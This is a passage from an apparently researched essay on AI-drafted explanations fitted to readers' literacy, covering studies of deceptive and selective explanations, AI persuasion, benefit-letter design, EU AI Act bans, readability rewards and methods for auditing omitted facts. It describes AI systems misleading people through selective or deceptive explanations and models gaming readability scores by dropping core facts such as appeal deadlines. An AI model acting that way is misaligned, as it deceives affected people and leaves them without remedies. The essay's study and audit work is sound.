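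An explanation can also mislead through its choice of which facts to mention. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. It used race and gender, which the law students they surveyed thought such a model should ignore. They produced a second set of rules that gave the same prediction 98.2% of the time but mentioned only acceptable facts, such as earlier time in jail. This was possible because other facts in a defendant's record correlate with race and gender and can stand in for them.

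Forty-one law students then saw either the model's real rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the real rules said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw the selective explanation. Each group had only about ten students, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. All the students knew something about bail decisions, so familiarity with the subject did not keep them from being misled. Being able to ask questions may have helped, since only one of six other students trusted the model when they could explore how it treated different races and genders.

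The model in this 2019 experiment was a short list of rules, far simpler than current AI, but an office can select true reasons in the same way with any software. Suppose a system flags the woman's claim mainly because of her neighborhood, and her file also lacks one bank statement. A letter mentioning only the missing statement would be true, but she would send the statement without ever learning that she had grounds to challenge the use of her address.

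### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Explanations can make false claims more believable. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated the truth of 20 news headlines on a five-point scale and could revise their ratings after seeing an AI's verdict. A false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a false verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

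Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, perhaps partly because honest explanations often confirmed what people already believed. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to be deceived. The explanations came from GPT-3, an obsolete model from 2020, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current systems.

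In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) used a newer model and looked at differences between readers. Their 205 participants saw answers to 40 test questions, 30 of them wrong, each with an explanation. When people relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 versus 4.59 out of 7). Participants were better at noticing errors on easy questions, but on biology and health questions they trusted wrong answers more than right ones.

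Fan and colleagues conclude that less educated people were among the most vulnerable, but the differences were small. Average trust in wrong answers was between 4.37 and 4.53 among people with less formal education, 4.38 among those with a master's degree and 4.31 among those with a doctorate. The explanations were not fitted to anyone's education. People tended to trust explanations most when they cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone, and usually trusted them less when they used flattery or sympathy. A misleading letter may therefore be most convincing when it looks professional, and a friendly tone is not a reliable warning sign.

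### Whether fitting a text makes it more persuasive

Current AI systems can be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. AI shifted people's views on British policy issues 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, and was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

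The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. People rarely noticed when its claims were false. A chatbot that answers claimants' questions about a refusal has room for that many claims, unlike a one-page letter.

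AI's lead over the human persuaders was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4), though subject knowledge is only one part of literacy. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would not help a claimant with 30 days to appeal, because the reassurance only has to last until the deadline.

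Evidence on whether personalized messages persuade better is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than general ones, and another that found personalization had only small effects. The second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 76,977 people. In it, training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompts increased it by up to 27%, while personalization mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

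Those were conversations, whereas a letter is closer to a single message. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which targeted single messages were no more persuasive than general ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes conflicting results on tailored messages. No experiment seems to have tested whether fitting a text to the reader's education or reading ability makes it more persuasive. The worry about fitted letters is therefore mainly about what the sender can safely leave out, and much less about whether fitted wording is especially persuasive.

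### Fewer appeals, more people without a remedy

An office can mislead people without anyone intending to. It might try several letters and keep the one that brings the fewest complaints, or reward a model for high satisfaction scores. Because readers can feel better informed without understanding more, a letter that reassures them could do better on either measure than one that shows them what to check.

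Suppose an office refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. Letter A explains the decision plainly. Letter B is friendlier and says that a trained team carefully reviewed the claim. Letter C is as plain as A but also lists the income and household size that the office used. Assume that appeals against wrong refusals always succeed and all other appeals fail.

| | Letter A | Letter B | Letter C |
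|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Total appeals | 160 | 80 | 160 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Wrongly refused people left without a remedy | 120 | 160 | 80 |

Letter B halves the number of appeals, sparing 40 people an appeal they would have lost but leaving 40 more without money they were owed. The office might not notice, because half of all appeals succeed under both letter A and letter B. Letter C brings as many appeals as letter A, but more of them come from people who should win. An office that judged the letters by how few appeals they brought would choose B, the worst of the three for people it had wrongly refused.

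Nobody seems to have measured how the tone of a refusal letter affects real appeals. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten Americans who had been refused food benefits at least once, and had them try a chatbot that explained the rules. The researchers suggest that believing an AI cares can make dealing with the system less stressful, but can also lead people to trust the AI too much. Nine of the ten had a university degree, so the interviews reveal little about people who struggle to read.

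Claimants may also be harder to reassure than volunteers. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and UK, in which benefit recipients were more skeptical of AI decisions than other people were. Telling participants they could appeal to a human raised trust only slightly. A warm letter might therefore prevent fewer appeals than in the example, at least if claimants knew AI had helped make the decision.

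### Jargon can suppress appeals too

A defender of fitted letters can reply that difficult letters also stop people from appealing. Suppose the office's old letter was so full of jargon that only 30 of the 200 wrongly refused people appealed. That left 170 people without a remedy, 10 more than with the friendly letter B, so even letter B is an improvement.

This is a good argument against leaving letters as they are. An office that knows claimants can't follow its letters, and keeps sending them because they discourage appeals, is also exploiting its readers' inability to understand. But the argument doesn't justify letter B, because the office could send letter C instead. Two experts on food benefits who advised Jo and colleagues stressed that explanations should be written at a fifth-grade reading level and keep all the necessary details.

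### What the EU's AI Act bans

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans some uses of AI that exploit people's vulnerabilities. According to EPR, a European network of organizations that provide services to disabled people, the ban covers only vulnerabilities that result from age, disability or a "specific socio-economic situation." It applies only if the system has the aim or effect of substantially distorting someone's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

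Low literacy is not on that list, so it probably doesn't qualify by itself, but it often accompanies something that does. A severe reading disorder might count as a disability, and many people who read poorly are old or poor. The European Commission interprets the ban in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). According to a summary on Mondaq, a website for legal articles, people in disadvantaged situations often have lower digital literacy, which makes exploitative AI harder for them to recognize or resist. The ban covers, for example, using AI to target people in low-income areas with advertisements for predatory financial products.

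The woman who is losing her housing benefit could argue that her economic situation is covered, and losing her home would be significant harm. It would be harder to show that the system exploited her situation. A reassuring letter sent to every claimant might not meet that condition. Her case would be stronger if the office had left out the income figures only for people it judged to be poor readers. A well-paid 40-year-old who reads badly but has no disability would probably not be covered.

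That reader might be able to use Article 5(1)(a), which bans harmful manipulative and deceptive techniques whether or not the target belongs to a vulnerable group. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that this ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines are not binding, each case needs its own assessment, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. Under either ban, a claimant would need evidence of what the system did, but her own letter would not show what the office had told other people.

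## How a model could be trained to explain at the right level

A benefits office decides which letters to send, but the model that drafts them already has habits from training. Developers shape those habits with written rules and with *rewards*, numerical scores that the model learns to raise. If a reward measures only how easy a text is to read, the model can raise its score by leaving out an appeal deadline.

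### What developers' rules ask for

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, tells models to write clearly "to maximize user understanding" and to avoid condescension and over-explaining (OpenAI, 2025). Both rules are guidelines, the lowest of five levels of authority, so instructions from a hospital using the model, or even the context, can override them.

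Both rules also focus on the user, who is the doctor in the case of a discharge letter. The Model Spec aims to prevent serious harm to "users or others", which would include the patient. But it acknowledges that a model running inside another company's software can't tell how its text relates to what an end user sees. When software will process the output, the model should produce exactly what it was instructed to, without asking clarifying questions. A benefits office therefore has to state in its prompt who will read the letter.

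OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the main changes, which concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what a model can do, not reading level. In OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Spec, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Those scores cover all the rules for text conversations, so they don't show how often the models explain things clearly.

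*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It distinguishes *principals*, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from people whose interests it should only consider. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing its interests. By analogy, a model drafting for a benefits office need not argue the claimant's case, but it should not mislead her. The analogy is imperfect because the claimant, unlike the other negotiator, does not take part in the conversation.

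Claude should generally follow a business's unusual instructions if they could have a legitimate purpose, but give them less benefit of the doubt the more harm they could do. By this test, Claude should readily follow "keep the letter to one page" but probably not "never mention the appeal deadline." The constitution also criticizes advice that withholds information out of "a worry that it will overwhelm us," a common excuse for leaving out risks.

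Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules, but accepts rules where mistakes are serious enough to make predictability essential. Someone who misses an appeal deadline can lose her home, so a fixed list of core facts would fit that approach.

### How HealthBench grades communication

Developers also need a way to measure whether a model explains well. OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on 5,000 health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese test, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for HealthBench, typically 11 per conversation. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks each answer against these criteria.

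One of HealthBench's seven themes is *expertise-tailored communication*. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), it checks whether a model fits its language and depth to the user, who may be a layperson or a health professional. This division doesn't separate laypeople who read well from those who read poorly. A model trained to match the user might also write a patient's discharge letter in a doctor's vocabulary because a doctor requested it.

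No current score for this theme seems to be public. OpenAI reported overall HealthBench scores of 32.0 for GPT-4o and 59.8 for o3, but both models are now old. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* says that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, performs about as well as the company's latest frontier models on a combination of health tests. HealthBench Professional, a newer test, covers work for clinicians, so a good score on it doesn't show that a model can write for patients. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 on this test and doctors scored 43.7.

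Developers can also use grading criteria as training rewards. *Health-SCORE* (2026) condenses HealthBench criteria into 29 general ones for this purpose. It started with HealthBench's theme on health data, where leading models did worst, rather than its communication theme.

A score that adds up many criteria can hide a serious omission. If an appeal deadline were one of 11 equally weighted criteria, a letter without it could still score 91%. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to answers that cover fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria per case, but an answer can meet that threshold without covering the most important criterion.

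### Google's scoring loop

Guidroz and colleagues improved the prompt for Google's Gemini model instead of retraining the model itself. Each round had four steps:

1. Gemini simplified 123 short texts, averaging 62 words, with the current prompt.
2. A second model rated how easy each new text was to read, from 1 to 10.
3. A third model split the original into separate claims, looked for each one in the new text, and recorded anything lost, added or distorted.
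4. Another model used the results to write a better prompt for the next round.

The prompt's score was the average readability rating minus the average error score. A text's error score was the total weight of its errors divided by 10.

| Error in the simplified text | Weight |
|---|---|
| Leaves out a whole claim | 2 |
| Loses a nuance or connotation | 2 |
| Makes a claim less specific | 1 |
| Adds something false | 4 |
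| Adds something off topic | 1 |
| Makes a claim false | 4 |
| Seriously distorts a claim | 3 |
| Slightly distorts a claim | 1 |

After 824 rounds, the scores had stopped improving. The researchers picked one of the best prompts by hand and added four examples. The resulting prompt produced the modest gains in Google's reader trial.

The researchers set the weights by their own judgment of how serious each error was, and the weights seem too low for a benefits letter. As described, the score falls by 0.2 points for each claim left out and rises by a full point when the text becomes one step easier. A prompt could therefore drop four claims from every text and still score higher if that made each text one step easier. Google's final prompt may not have done this.

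The loop also weights all claims equally, so an appeal deadline counts no more than a passing remark. Changing "within 30 days" to "soon" might lower the score by only 0.1 points, for lost specificity. An office could keep the method but penalize mistakes on its listed core facts much more heavily.

### Rewarding a target literacy level

In *Speaking at the Right Level*, Song, Anik and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer false health claims on social media in versions for readers with low, medium and high health literacy. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model receives a reward for each answer it produces and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that earned the highest rewards.

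They used 440 Reddit posts, mainly about COVID-19, that human annotators had labeled as health misinformation. They trained the models on 80% of the posts and tested them on the rest. Before training on these posts, they trained the models on existing replies to false claims on Twitter so that the models would not refuse to engage with misinformation.

For each post, the system first searches a collection of documents, including research articles, government fact sheets and material written for children. It keeps only evidence that suits the target level, according to a simulated reader and the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which gives easier text a higher score. The target range is 80 to 100 for low literacy, 60 to 79 for medium and 0 to 59 for high.

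The model then writes four replies, and each receives a reward:

Reward = 0.5 × readability + 0.5 × preference

The readability part is

σ((*F* − *L*) / *s*) − σ((*F* − *R*) / *s*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

*F* is the reply's reading ease, *L* and *R* are the ends of the target range, and *s* sets how sharply the reward falls outside that range. With a range of 80 to 100 and *s* = 2, a reply at 90 gets a reward of 0.99, one at 80 gets 0.50 and one at 70 gets 0.01. For the preference part, GPT-4o-mini rates the reply from 1 to 5 in the role of a reader at the target level. Training favors the best-scoring of the four replies and penalizes drifting too far from the original model.

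The table compares the trained system with the same model given only a prompt. The first measure is how far, on average, the replies fell outside the target range, in reading-ease points.

| Model | Points outside range, prompt → trained | Simulated preference, prompt → trained | Factually correct replies, prompt → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 2.74 → 0.90 | 0.75 → 0.74 | 87% → 91% |
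| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1.66 → 2.06 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 83% → 90% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8.55 → 1.31 | 0.64 → 0.69 | 54% → 71% |

Training moved both Llama models closer to the target range but moved Qwen further from it. Preference barely changed for the two larger models, although it made up half the reward. Much of the gain in accuracy came from looking up evidence, which alone raised the three models' accuracy to 89%, 87% and 66%. All three are small by current standards, and a stronger model might reach the target range with just a prompt.

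A more serious problem for discharge letters is that the method changes content as well as wording. Readers with low literacy get evidence from the easiest documents, so a fact that appears only in a research article may never reach them. The accuracy check would not detect this omission, because it tested only whether the statements in a reply were true. Some of the easiest documents were also written for children, which could make replies to adults sound childish.

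Someone who comes across such a reply on Reddit never asked the model anything, so they resemble an affected person more than a chatbot user does. But many people read the same public reply, so no single level of explanation can suit them all.

### An objective that counts missing facts

A better reward would measure what people understood and penalize missing content:

Score = *U* − *aM* − *bV*

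*U* is the percentage of comprehension questions that readers answer correctly. *M* is the number of core facts missing from the draft, and *V* is the number of core facts that differ between the draft and the version other readers get. The weights *a* and *b* set the size of the penalties.

Of the two plain rewrites of the housing letter, draft A leaves out the appeal deadline, and draft B is complete but slightly harder to read. Suppose that readers correctly answer 95% of questions about what draft A says and 90% about draft B, that *a* is 20 and *b* is 10, and that other claimants get a complete letter. For Google's score, suppose that the readability model gives A an 8 and B a 7.

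| Reward | Draft A, no deadline | Draft B, complete | Preferred draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading grade level (lower is better) | 4.6 | 5.0 | A |
| Google's score | 8 − 0.2 = 7.8 | 7 | A |
| Understanding alone | 95 | 90 | A |
| Understanding with both penalties | 95 − 20 − 10 = 65 | 90 | B |

Draft A scores well on understanding because nobody asked its readers about the deadline. The questions should come from the list of core facts rather than from the draft. The housing letter has six core facts, so with one question on each, A's readers could score at most 83%. The penalties would still matter for longer documents. In a discharge letter with 20 core facts, leaving one out would lower the understanding score by at most five points, and easier wording elsewhere could make up for that.

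Each penalty catches errors that the other misses. A model penalized only for differences between versions could leave the deadline out of all of them. Penalizing only missing facts would still allow two versions to give different deadlines. A complete objective would also penalize invented statements, as Google's does.

An office should refuse to send any draft that lacks a core fact, such as a deadline, however easy it is to read. The same rule would work badly during training. If all four drafts in a group lacked a core fact and scored zero, the model could not learn which was closest to complete. Developers could instead penalize each missing fact during training and apply the strict rule only before a draft is sent.

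Merely telling a model to keep the content fixed may not be enough, since that instruction had little effect in MIRA.

### What grade formulas and approval reward

Developers often use measures that are easier to apply than tests of understanding. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (Kafle, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about diabetes and checks each answer with the Flesch-Kincaid formula. If an answer scores above grade 6, the system identifies whether long sentences or long words raised the score and prompts the model to fix them, up to three times. Of 30 answers, 29 met the target, and the average grade was 4.27, compared with 7.08 without simplification.

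The system also gives the model about 30 replacements for medical terms, such as "blood sugar test" for "glycated haemoglobin." The new phrase is shorter and more familiar, but it could equally mean the finger-prick test that many patients do at home. Glycated haemoglobin reflects average blood sugar over roughly the past three months, so a patient who confused the two tests could misread the result. "Three-month blood sugar test" would be clearer but longer.

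Grade formulas can also discourage good layout. Kafle and colleagues corrected their software because standard tools gave bulleted lists the wrong score, presumably by counting a whole list as one sentence. A model trained on the uncorrected score might avoid lists, even for a patient who needs to see five medicines on separate lines.

Ten people rated the answers for ease, trust and satisfaction, and in 45 of 49 responses they said they would use the tool again. Nobody tested what they had understood. Rewarding a model for such ratings can favor reassurance over information, since people in the Social Security experiment were about equally satisfied with useful and empty explanations.

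In Song and colleagues' study, the larger Llama model's politeness score rose from 0.41 to 0.84 after training, although the training did not directly reward politeness. The simulated readers may have favored courteous replies, or the model may have learned courtesy from the Twitter replies. Two experts who read 50 of the trained model's replies noticed that many opened with phrases like "Thank you for sharing." Such phrases do no harm on Reddit, but in a refusal letter, thanks and sympathy could replace the reasons for the decision.

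### Whether AI can imitate a less literate reader

Developers have good reason to use a model to simulate the reader, because testing real people's understanding is slow and expensive. Even Song and colleagues' small experiment needed more than 4,000 ratings to cover four replies to each of 352 training posts, in each of three passes through the data. In pilot studies, Guidroz and colleagues found that paid volunteers often wrote answers too short to show what they had understood, so the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions.

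Song and colleagues tested their simulated readers by comparing the model's ratings with those of people at all three literacy levels, who also took a short health-literacy survey. The correlations were 0.68 for low literacy, 0.67 for medium and 0.61 for high. At 0.68, the simulated ratings account for about 46% of the variation in people's ratings. This makes them useful for comparing large numbers of replies, but they can be far off for any single reply.

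This check covered only what people preferred. A reward for understanding requires a model that misunderstands the same sentences people do, and the check did not show whether this model would. A model asked to act as a weak reader might stumble over long words, because people usually describe weak readers that way. It might not predict that a university professor does not know what sodium is, or that a claimant thinks "appeal" means asking for charity.

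Average scores could hide differences between what real and simulated patients misunderstand. Suppose both groups answer six of ten questions about a discharge letter correctly, but the real patients make mistakes about when to take their tablets, while the simulated ones make mistakes about the name of the disease. Training on the simulated answers would improve the sentence about the disease but leave real patients as confused about their tablets as before.

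Researchers could test whether simulated readers make the same mistakes as people with limited literacy by giving both groups the same letters and questions, then comparing their answers question by question. Until the mistakes match, developers could use simulated readers to discard bad drafts cheaply, but they should choose the final draft by testing with real readers.

### Training one plain style with optional detail

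A developer could also train a model to write one plain version for everyone, followed by more detail under clear headings. Song and colleagues asked simulated readers at each level to rate replies written for the other levels, and the results give this approach some unexpected support.

| What readers receive | Low literacy | Medium literacy | High literacy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched versions from the trained system | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
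| Medium version for everyone, prompt alone | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Low version for everyone, prompt alone | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| High version for everyone, prompt alone | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

Giving everyone the medium version from a model with no special training did almost exactly as well as matching each reader to a version from the trained system. Only the high-literacy version did badly when everyone got it. These results are a model's guesses about what readers would like, so they can't show whether one version informs everyone equally well. But they show that a tailoring system can reach its target levels and still please readers no more than a single text of moderate difficulty.

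The objective above needs only small changes to train this style. The developer could calculate *U* from the readers who understood least, so that gains among graduates could not offset losses among people who struggle to read. *M* would apply to the main text, which would have to contain every core fact even if the detail also included it. *V* would count contradictions between the main text and the detail.

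Training a model to use a single style may also be less likely to teach it bad habits. Askell and colleagues write that training Claude on even narrow behavior often has broad effects on how it understands itself. They worry, for example, that a rule to always recommend professional help could teach Claude to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A model that learned to give some readers simpler evidence might similarly learn that those readers need to know less, and then leave things out even when nobody had asked for a simple answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether fitting explanations to readers' literacy has this effect.

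Some readers will still want a different version. The woman with the housing letter might ask the office for a worked example of how it counted her income, and a retired nurse might ask for the full clinical letter. The same model could write either one on request.

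## How adapted explanations can be audited

An auditor can check whether a system gives some people fuller explanations than others, which a claimant who sees only their own letter can't do. The auditor lists the core facts of a case, has the system explain the case to readers who differ only in stated or implied literacy, and counts how many of those facts each version includes. The auditor can then test whether real readers understand the versions equally well, and check records of appeals or readmissions to see what people did afterward.

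### Listing the core facts

The auditor should compile the list from the case file, the law and clinical guidelines before reading any draft. Copying it from one document is risky. According to the scoring instructions for *DischargeBench*, the hospital notes in that test leave out about 69% of the warning signs that standard care requires. A letter with the same gaps would get full marks against a list taken from those notes.

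It is generally hard to decide which facts in a medical text are essential. *PlainMedScale* (2026), a collection of German and English medical texts at several levels of difficulty, explains that simplifying always removes something, and that whether the loss matters depends on the text's purpose. Comparing versions people wrote for different readers can help show which facts to keep. A benefits letter has a clearer purpose, because the claimant must be able to check the decision and contest it in time.

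A large hospital can't write a list by hand for every patient. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a model on past admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record a doctor would include in a summary. For a new patient, the model picks the 100 sentences most likely to be included, and a language model checks which of them are missing from an AI-written summary. Two clinicians reviewed ten suspected omissions in each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model also judged which sentences were important.

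The check costs at most 13 cents and takes under 20 seconds, so a hospital could run it on every draft. But those summaries were written for clinicians, and doctors have little reason to explain to colleagues when to call an ambulance. A tool for checking letters to patients should therefore be based on good examples of such letters.

### Generating matched versions

The auditor then takes one case file and changes only the description of the reader. One copy might say that the patient reads poorly, another that he reads well, and a third might not mention his reading. To test how the system responds to hints about literacy, the auditor can add a detail such as forgotten reading glasses, or reword a claimant's application in simpler language while keeping the facts the same. Xu and colleagues matched typed questions in this way, but an audit of letters would match records.

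A model may write a different letter each time, so the auditor needs several drafts of each version. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend collecting all the results within a short period, in case the company updates its system partway through. They also recommend choosing the sample, the measure and the pass mark before seeing any data, because an auditor who chose them afterward could pick whichever test gave a convenient answer.

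### Counting facts with an AI judge

For each core fact, the scorer records whether the letter states it fully, vaguely, wrongly or not at all. Giving a vague deadline, such as "soon," is as bad for the claimant as omitting it.

An audit of thousands of letters needs a language model to score them. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that the models of the time were poor at noticing what someone had removed from a text, but did much better when placeholders marked the gaps. The auditor should therefore give the model the list of facts and ask whether the letter includes each one, instead of asking what is missing.

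Software can also misclassify reworded facts as omitted. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested whether a summary depends on a chosen fact in its source. With four models, the method distinguished covered facts from omitted ones with a c-statistic of 0.764 to 0.825, where 0.5 is guessing. After adjustment for harmless paraphrases, the c-statistic fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. This is a serious weakness for checking plain-language letters, which consist largely of paraphrase.

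An error of this kind can create a gap that doesn't exist. Suppose that a full letter and a plain one each lack 20% of the core facts, and that the judge catches 90% of the missing facts in both. It also wrongly reports some facts as missing: 2% of those present in the full letter, but 8% in the plain one, where the wording differs more from the list. The reported share of missing facts is

*f* + (*h* − *f*) × true share,

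where *h* is the share of missing facts the judge catches and *f* is its false-alarm rate. This gives 19.6% for the full letter and 24.4% for the plain one, an apparent gap of almost five points between equally complete letters.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for such errors by having people label a small sample to estimate *h* and *f*. They then adjust the pass mark and make it stricter to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. An auditor of adapted letters should label a sample of each version, because using one set of error rates for all versions would not remove the false gap in this example.

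### What DischargeBench tests

*DischargeBench* automates a similar process for conversations. An AI educator is given the literacy level of a simulated patient and explains a hospital discharge to them, and another model scores the result. The 320 cases come from real hospital records, 20 from each of 16 disease categories. Half the patients have low health literacy and half have high. They also differ in education, how well they remember their medical history, and personality, which is neutral, anxious, distrustful, highly conscientious or inclined to play down symptoms.

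The simulated low-literacy patient misreads dosing intervals and may nod to hide confusion. After the conversation, the judge answers up to 21 yes-or-no questions about what the educator covered, such as the exact dose of a new medicine. The judge also looks for unsafe advice and rates the quality of the conversation. The patient then answers six questions about the diagnosis, treatments, medicines, follow-up and warning signs. The researchers first remove the medical details from its instructions, so that it has to rely on the conversation.

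Of eight models, GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 0.70 out of 1 for coverage and 0.72 for comprehension. Newer models would probably score higher. The coverage scores are somewhat too low, because educators lost points for not discussing procedures in some cases where the patient had none. The patient's personality made a large difference. GPT-5.5 scored 0.80 for comprehension with neutral patients but 0.53 with distrustful ones.

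*DischargeBench* does not report coverage or comprehension by literacy, so its results don't show whether educators told low-literacy patients less. Each case also has only one patient profile, so the low-literacy and high-literacy patients have different illnesses and medicines. Running every case at both literacy levels would fix this. Coverage would be a better measure than comprehension for that comparison, because a simulated patient instructed to misunderstand could score badly on comprehension even after a perfect explanation.

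On coverage, the judge agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (kappa 0.60 against 0.69), and on comprehension the gap was wider (0.62 against 0.82). The simulated patients sometimes broke character, and in 7.6% of GPT-5.5's completed conversations they revealed that they were AI. The simulated patients were all aged 18 to 65, spoke fluent English and had no known dementia, which excludes the 71-year-old and many other people who need the most help. The test is intended as a screening step before trials with people, which is also appropriate given the doubts about whether simulated readers make the same mistakes as real ones.

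### How many checks an audit needs

Suppose that letters for strong readers contain 80% of the core facts and letters for weak readers contain 75%. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall (80% *power*), with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of checks for each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25] / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090

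The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this kind of calculation.

Each check covers one fact in one letter, so with six core facts per letter, 1,090 checks would take about 182 letters per group if the checks were independent. They usually aren't, because a draft that drops one fact may well drop another. If the correlation between facts in the same letter is 0.2, the auditor needs twice as many checks, or about 360 letters per group. Drafts about the same claimant aren't independent of each other either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models underestimate their statistical error by 40% to 60%.

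Auditors need to check less material when the versions are matched, because they can compare each fact across the two. Suppose 7% of the facts appear only in the strong reader's version and 2% only in the weak reader's. The net fall is still five percentage points, but about 280 independent pairs are enough to detect it.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An office that checks only a handful of letters and finds no significant difference can't conclude that it treats all readers equally. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, explains that a study may find no significant difference simply because it was too small. Huang and Hooker add that even trivial differences will be significant in a very large study.

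The auditor can solve this by deciding in advance how large a gap would matter, which sets the *equivalence margin*. The auditor then calculates a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true gap. Huang and Hooker give a pass if the whole interval is inside the margin and a fail if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise, there is too little information to decide, which does not count as a pass. The table applies this rule to three invented audits with a margin of three points.

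| Checks per group | Coverage, strong readers → weak readers | Fall in points (90% interval) | Ordinary test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% → 72% | 8 (−1.9 to 17.9) | Not significant | Too little information |
| 2,000 | 80% → 72% | 8 (5.8 to 10.2) | Significant | Fail |
| 10,000 | 80% → 78.5% | 1.5 (0.6 to 2.4) | Significant | Pass |

The smallest audit shows the same eight-point fall as the audit that fails. The margin rule requires an office to prove that the gap is small, so the office gains nothing by checking too few letters.

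If the auditor only wants to know whether explanations for weak readers cover less, a one-sided test is enough. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* notes that such tests need fewer participants. With true coverage of 80% in both groups and a margin of three percentage points, the one-sided test needs about 2,200 independent checks per group, compared with 3,050 for the two-sided test.

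The choice of margin can determine the audit's result, so the auditor has to justify it at the planning stage, as *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* says of medical trials. Small losses can also add up. Axelsson warns that treatment C may be nearly as good as B, and B nearly as good as A, while C is much worse than A. If an office compared each new model only with the previous one, five updates that each lost two points of coverage would all pass, despite a total loss of ten points. The office should compare every update with the same standard version.

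An appeal deadline is too important to leave out of any letter, and sampling can't show that every letter includes it. If an auditor reads 300 letters and finds the deadline in all of them, about 1% of all letters could still lack it, which is 500 a year for an office that sends 50,000. But software can easily find a date, so the office can check every letter before mailing it.

### Testing real readers and following what they do

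A complete letter can still confuse people, so the auditor also needs to test the letters on patients or claimants like those who get them, including people who struggle to read. The auditor randomly assigns each person a version, then asks them to state the core facts in their own words, with questions taken from the list. If 80% of readers can state the deadline from one version and 65% from the other, about 135 people per group are enough to detect the difference. Detecting a five-point difference would again take about 1,090 per group.

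A careless audit can make two versions of an explanation look equally effective when they aren't. Axelsson warns that real differences look smaller when people don't receive a treatment properly, and the same would happen if half the participants never read their letter. The auditor should record who read it and report results both for those people and for all participants.

The last step is to check what people do after they receive an explanation. A benefits office could randomly send some claimants the standard letter and others the adapted one, then compare how many appeal in time. A letter can be harmful even if the total number of appeals looks fine, so the office should also review a random sample of refusals, including uncontested ones, to find out how many wrongly refused people appeal. A hospital could compare missed follow-up visits, uncollected prescriptions and readmissions.

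### Records an institution should keep

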